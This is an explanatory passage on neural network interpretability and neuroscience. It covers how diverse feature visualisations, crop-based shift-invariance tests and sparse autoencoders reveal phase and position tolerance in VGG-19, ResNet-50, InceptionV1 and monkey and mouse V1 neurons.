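The Gram matrix records which channels are active together, but not where. If a field of stripes shifts sideways, the responses shift with it, and the sums stay the same apart from the effects of borders and stride. This term therefore can't reward a search for producing the same stripes at several phases, and pushes the images towards different textures instead. Cadena and colleagues measure the distance between the full response maps of the preceding convolutional layer, position by position, so a shifted grating counts as a different image.

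Olah and colleagues used diverse images for other purposes. For one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the ordinary image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and photographs that excited the unit suggested that it mostly responded to fur-like texture. Olah and colleagues also warn that encouraging diversity can introduce unrelated details, including eyes, or make images differ in unnatural ways. Any diversity term has these drawbacks, so it helps to check that every image in the batch excites the unit.

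The way a search measures the difference between images can determine which kind of tolerance it reveals. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to look for images that changed the network's representation at an earlier stage as much as possible while keeping a unit's response close to its level for a reference image. For the class units at the end of ResNet50, maximising the change in pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast. Maximising the change in a middle layer altered texture, and maximising it in a late layer altered pose. If a search returns similar-looking images, the unit may tolerate little variation, or the search may have measured the wrong kind of difference.

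### Testing a texture by cropping it

Cadena and colleagues applied their search to VGG-19, mainly to conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer, where each unit takes input from a patch of the image 24 pixels across. Earlier work had found that responses around this layer predicted the activity of cells in monkey V1 better than responses in other layers did, so they expected to find something like complex cells there.

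As a control, they compared the trained layer with one that had the same architecture but random weights, because random filters can also produce clean gratings. All 256 trained units tolerated more variety than the random ones. For each trained unit, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images in the batch while reducing activation by no more than 10 per cent. For some units the distance rose a hundredfold. These increases are relative to each unit's result without the diversity term, so the largest may come partly from searches that had returned nearly identical images.

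The trained units ranged between two extremes, which Cadena and colleagues call texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The scale and colour of the lines matter, but their position and orientation don't. One shape detector responds to a circular pattern in the lower half of its field. Moving the pattern weakens the response, but its size, colours and the phase of its contours can vary.

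The shift invariance index measures how far a unit ignores position. It uses a texture twice as wide as the receptive field, optimised to maximise the unit's average activation over all possible crops, each seen through a soft round window. The index is this average divided by the unit's average activation for the diverse images. It is close to 1 if every crop of the texture activates the unit as strongly as an image made for one position.

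This ratio distinguishes filter A from an energy model, although the channel images of both contain stripes. Under a pixel limit, filter A scores 1.5 for stripes and 4 for its best patch, a ratio of 0.38. The energy model built from the light-bar and odd filters averages 6.12 for stripes with a period of six pixels and scores 6.25 for its best patch, a ratio of 0.98.

A high ratio doesn't always mean that a unit tolerates sliding stripes. A unit that responds most to a flat colour also scores 1, because all crops of a flat field are the same. If the diverse images show the stripes at many phases, the unit does tolerate sliding.

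Cadena and colleagues also averaged each of the 15 pairs of a unit's six diverse images pixel by pixel, restored the original contrast and measured the response. Many shape detectors still responded strongly. The researchers suggest that such a unit consists of several parts at fixed places, each behaving like a complex cell. As an illustration, they built a corner detector from two energy models, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge. Each edge can slide a little without losing the response, and adding two good images gives two edges with new phases. By contrast, averaging two images for a texture detector usually spoiled the texture.

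A plain complex cell would score high on both measures, because two gratings of the same period add up to another grating of that period unless they cancel. In VGG-19, however, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, most clearly in the third block of layers. Within that block, units in the later layers were also less tolerant of shifts.

### Why the channel image can't settle the question

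Optimising a texture over all crops is close to maximising a channel over all positions, which has a drawback that Cadena and colleagues point out. The optimised image has to work at every position, so it would be shift-invariant by construction even if each unit in the channel responded only to an exact phase.

When they maximise one of their shape detectors by itself, the image shows a circular pattern at the top right, with rays pointing towards the bottom left. When they maximise it over all crops, the result looks like a field of oriented edges. Unlike the circle, edges can fit at every position at once, and they excite the unit enough to raise the average. Anyone who saw only that texture would probably call the unit an edge or texture detector.

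In the first layer, anyone can check a misleading texture against the printed weights. For a unit several layers deep, comparing a single-position image with crops of a texture partly replaces that check.

### VGG-19, ResNet-50 and monkey cortex

Cadena and colleagues repeated the tests on early layers of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields were about the same size as those in VGG-19. At the 90 per cent threshold, the images varied less on average. Hardly any units had crops that looked like the images made for one position, and the shift invariance indices were much lower. Averages of pairs still excited the units strongly, so tolerance to small local changes remained common.

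Both networks had learned to classify ImageNet with comparable accuracy, so the same task can lead different architectures to different degrees of phase invariance. Cadena and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why VGG works better than newer networks for synthesising textures and transferring artistic styles. It is unknown which architectural feature causes the difference, because the two networks differ in depth, filter size, stride and normalisation as well as in ResNet's skip connections.

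They also ran the search on a three-layer network trained to predict how cells in monkey V1 respond to natural images. It recovered both known types, simple cells whose images all had the same phase and complex cells whose images covered many phases. They saw no other kind of invariance and concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major one. This conclusion depends on the network's accuracy, because they did not run the search on the cells themselves.

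Later searches on models of monkey V1 have also recovered known invariances. Tausani and colleagues describe two such searches, by Baroni and colleagues (2023) and Bashiri and colleagues (2025). Both train a small network that generates an image from pixel coordinates and one or two extra numbers. As those extra numbers change, the image changes smoothly but still excites the same cell, so for a complex cell a single number can represent phase.

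### Cells that ignore position in half their field

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, tested such predictions in awake mice. They recorded thousands of V1 neurons while showing the mice 5,100 natural images, and trained networks overnight to predict the responses. For each chosen neuron, they generated 20 images that were as different as possible, maximising the smallest pixel distance between any two. In the model, each image had to produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's response to its best image. The next day, they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons.

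As expected, the search found one phase for simulated simple cells and many phases for simulated complex cells. In the mice, the 20 images together produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the model had predicted. As a control, Ding and colleagues changed the best image in random directions, by no more than the 20 images differed from it. These versions produced only 55 per cent of the response to the 20 images, so the neurons did not tolerate just any small change.

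Most neurons fell between the simple and complex extremes, and only a small group resembled classic complex cells. In many of the others, one part of the receptive field responded best to a fixed pattern, while the rest responded to almost any crop of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

They checked this by extending the texture test of Cadena and colleagues. Texture crops that filled the whole receptive field produced 31 per cent of the response to the original diverse images. When they kept the fixed part of the best image and put texture crops only in the other part, the response rose to 86 per cent. These experiments mostly used neurons with especially varied images, but a check on randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

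A single score for the whole field can therefore hide differences between its parts. A unit with an intermediate shift invariance index might tolerate small shifts everywhere, or large shifts in one half and none in the other. The division would also be hard to see in a channel image, because the fixed part of one unit's field overlaps the variable part of its neighbour's. In about three quarters of the mouse neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues compare this with units in artificial networks that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture.

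They also looked for signs of Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy in a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of its synapses. Neurons that received a connection tended to have more varied images than the neurons that sent it. On a scale from 0 (an ideal simple cell) to 1 (an ideal complex cell), the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs that were close enough to connect but did not. This supports a hierarchy, but the difference is small and comes from 19 sending neurons. It also doesn't show that simple cells with staggered phases converge on one complex cell, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed.

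### When one unit holds several features

All of these tests treat a unit as having one preference. That assumption can already fail in GoogLeNet's second layer. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the network's first five layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations of all channels at one position as

a ≈ b + Σ_i f_i · d_i,

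where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction learned from many examples, and f_i is the strength of that feature. Training favours solutions in which only a few features are active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing, even when single channels respond to several.

Channel 44 of the second layer is one such case. The OpenAI survey of early GoogLeNet could not classify it. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A shift test on the whole channel would blend the responses to these features. The channel might respond to the Gabor patterns at any phase but to a colour contrast only at the right position, and the diverse images would show a mix of both.

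Gorton calls the study a very early report and doesn't claim that its examples cover the layers systematically. The second-layer features also look like complex Gabors, judging by their optimised images and the photographs that excite them. Gorton measured how features in a later layer respond to artificial curves of different orientations, but not how the Gabor features respond to a sliding grating.

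The Lucent library's copy of GoogLeNet normalised responses slightly differently from the original, and Gorton found in the same work that this changed the network's behaviour significantly. First-layer images are unaffected because normalisation comes after the first layer, but an image of a complex Gabor unit made with the uncorrected copy may not describe the original network.

Follow-up studies have moved to later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined five layers in the middle of GoogLeNet and found, among other features, some for animals facing left or right. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) is more relevant to stripes. It studies the fifth of the early layers, training a model to predict the activations for 32 versions of an image (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection)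 from the activations for the original. Comparing a feature's predictions for different rotations shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged.

Curve features repeated only after a full turn, while a line feature also repeated after half a turn. Half a turn swaps the dark and light sides of an edge, so an edge feature that repeats after half a turn responds the same whichever side is dark. But a light bar and the even-symmetric filter that detects it also look the same after half a turn, and that filter is as sensitive to phase as any other simple cell. To test phase invariance, the set of transformations would have to include small shifts across the stripes.
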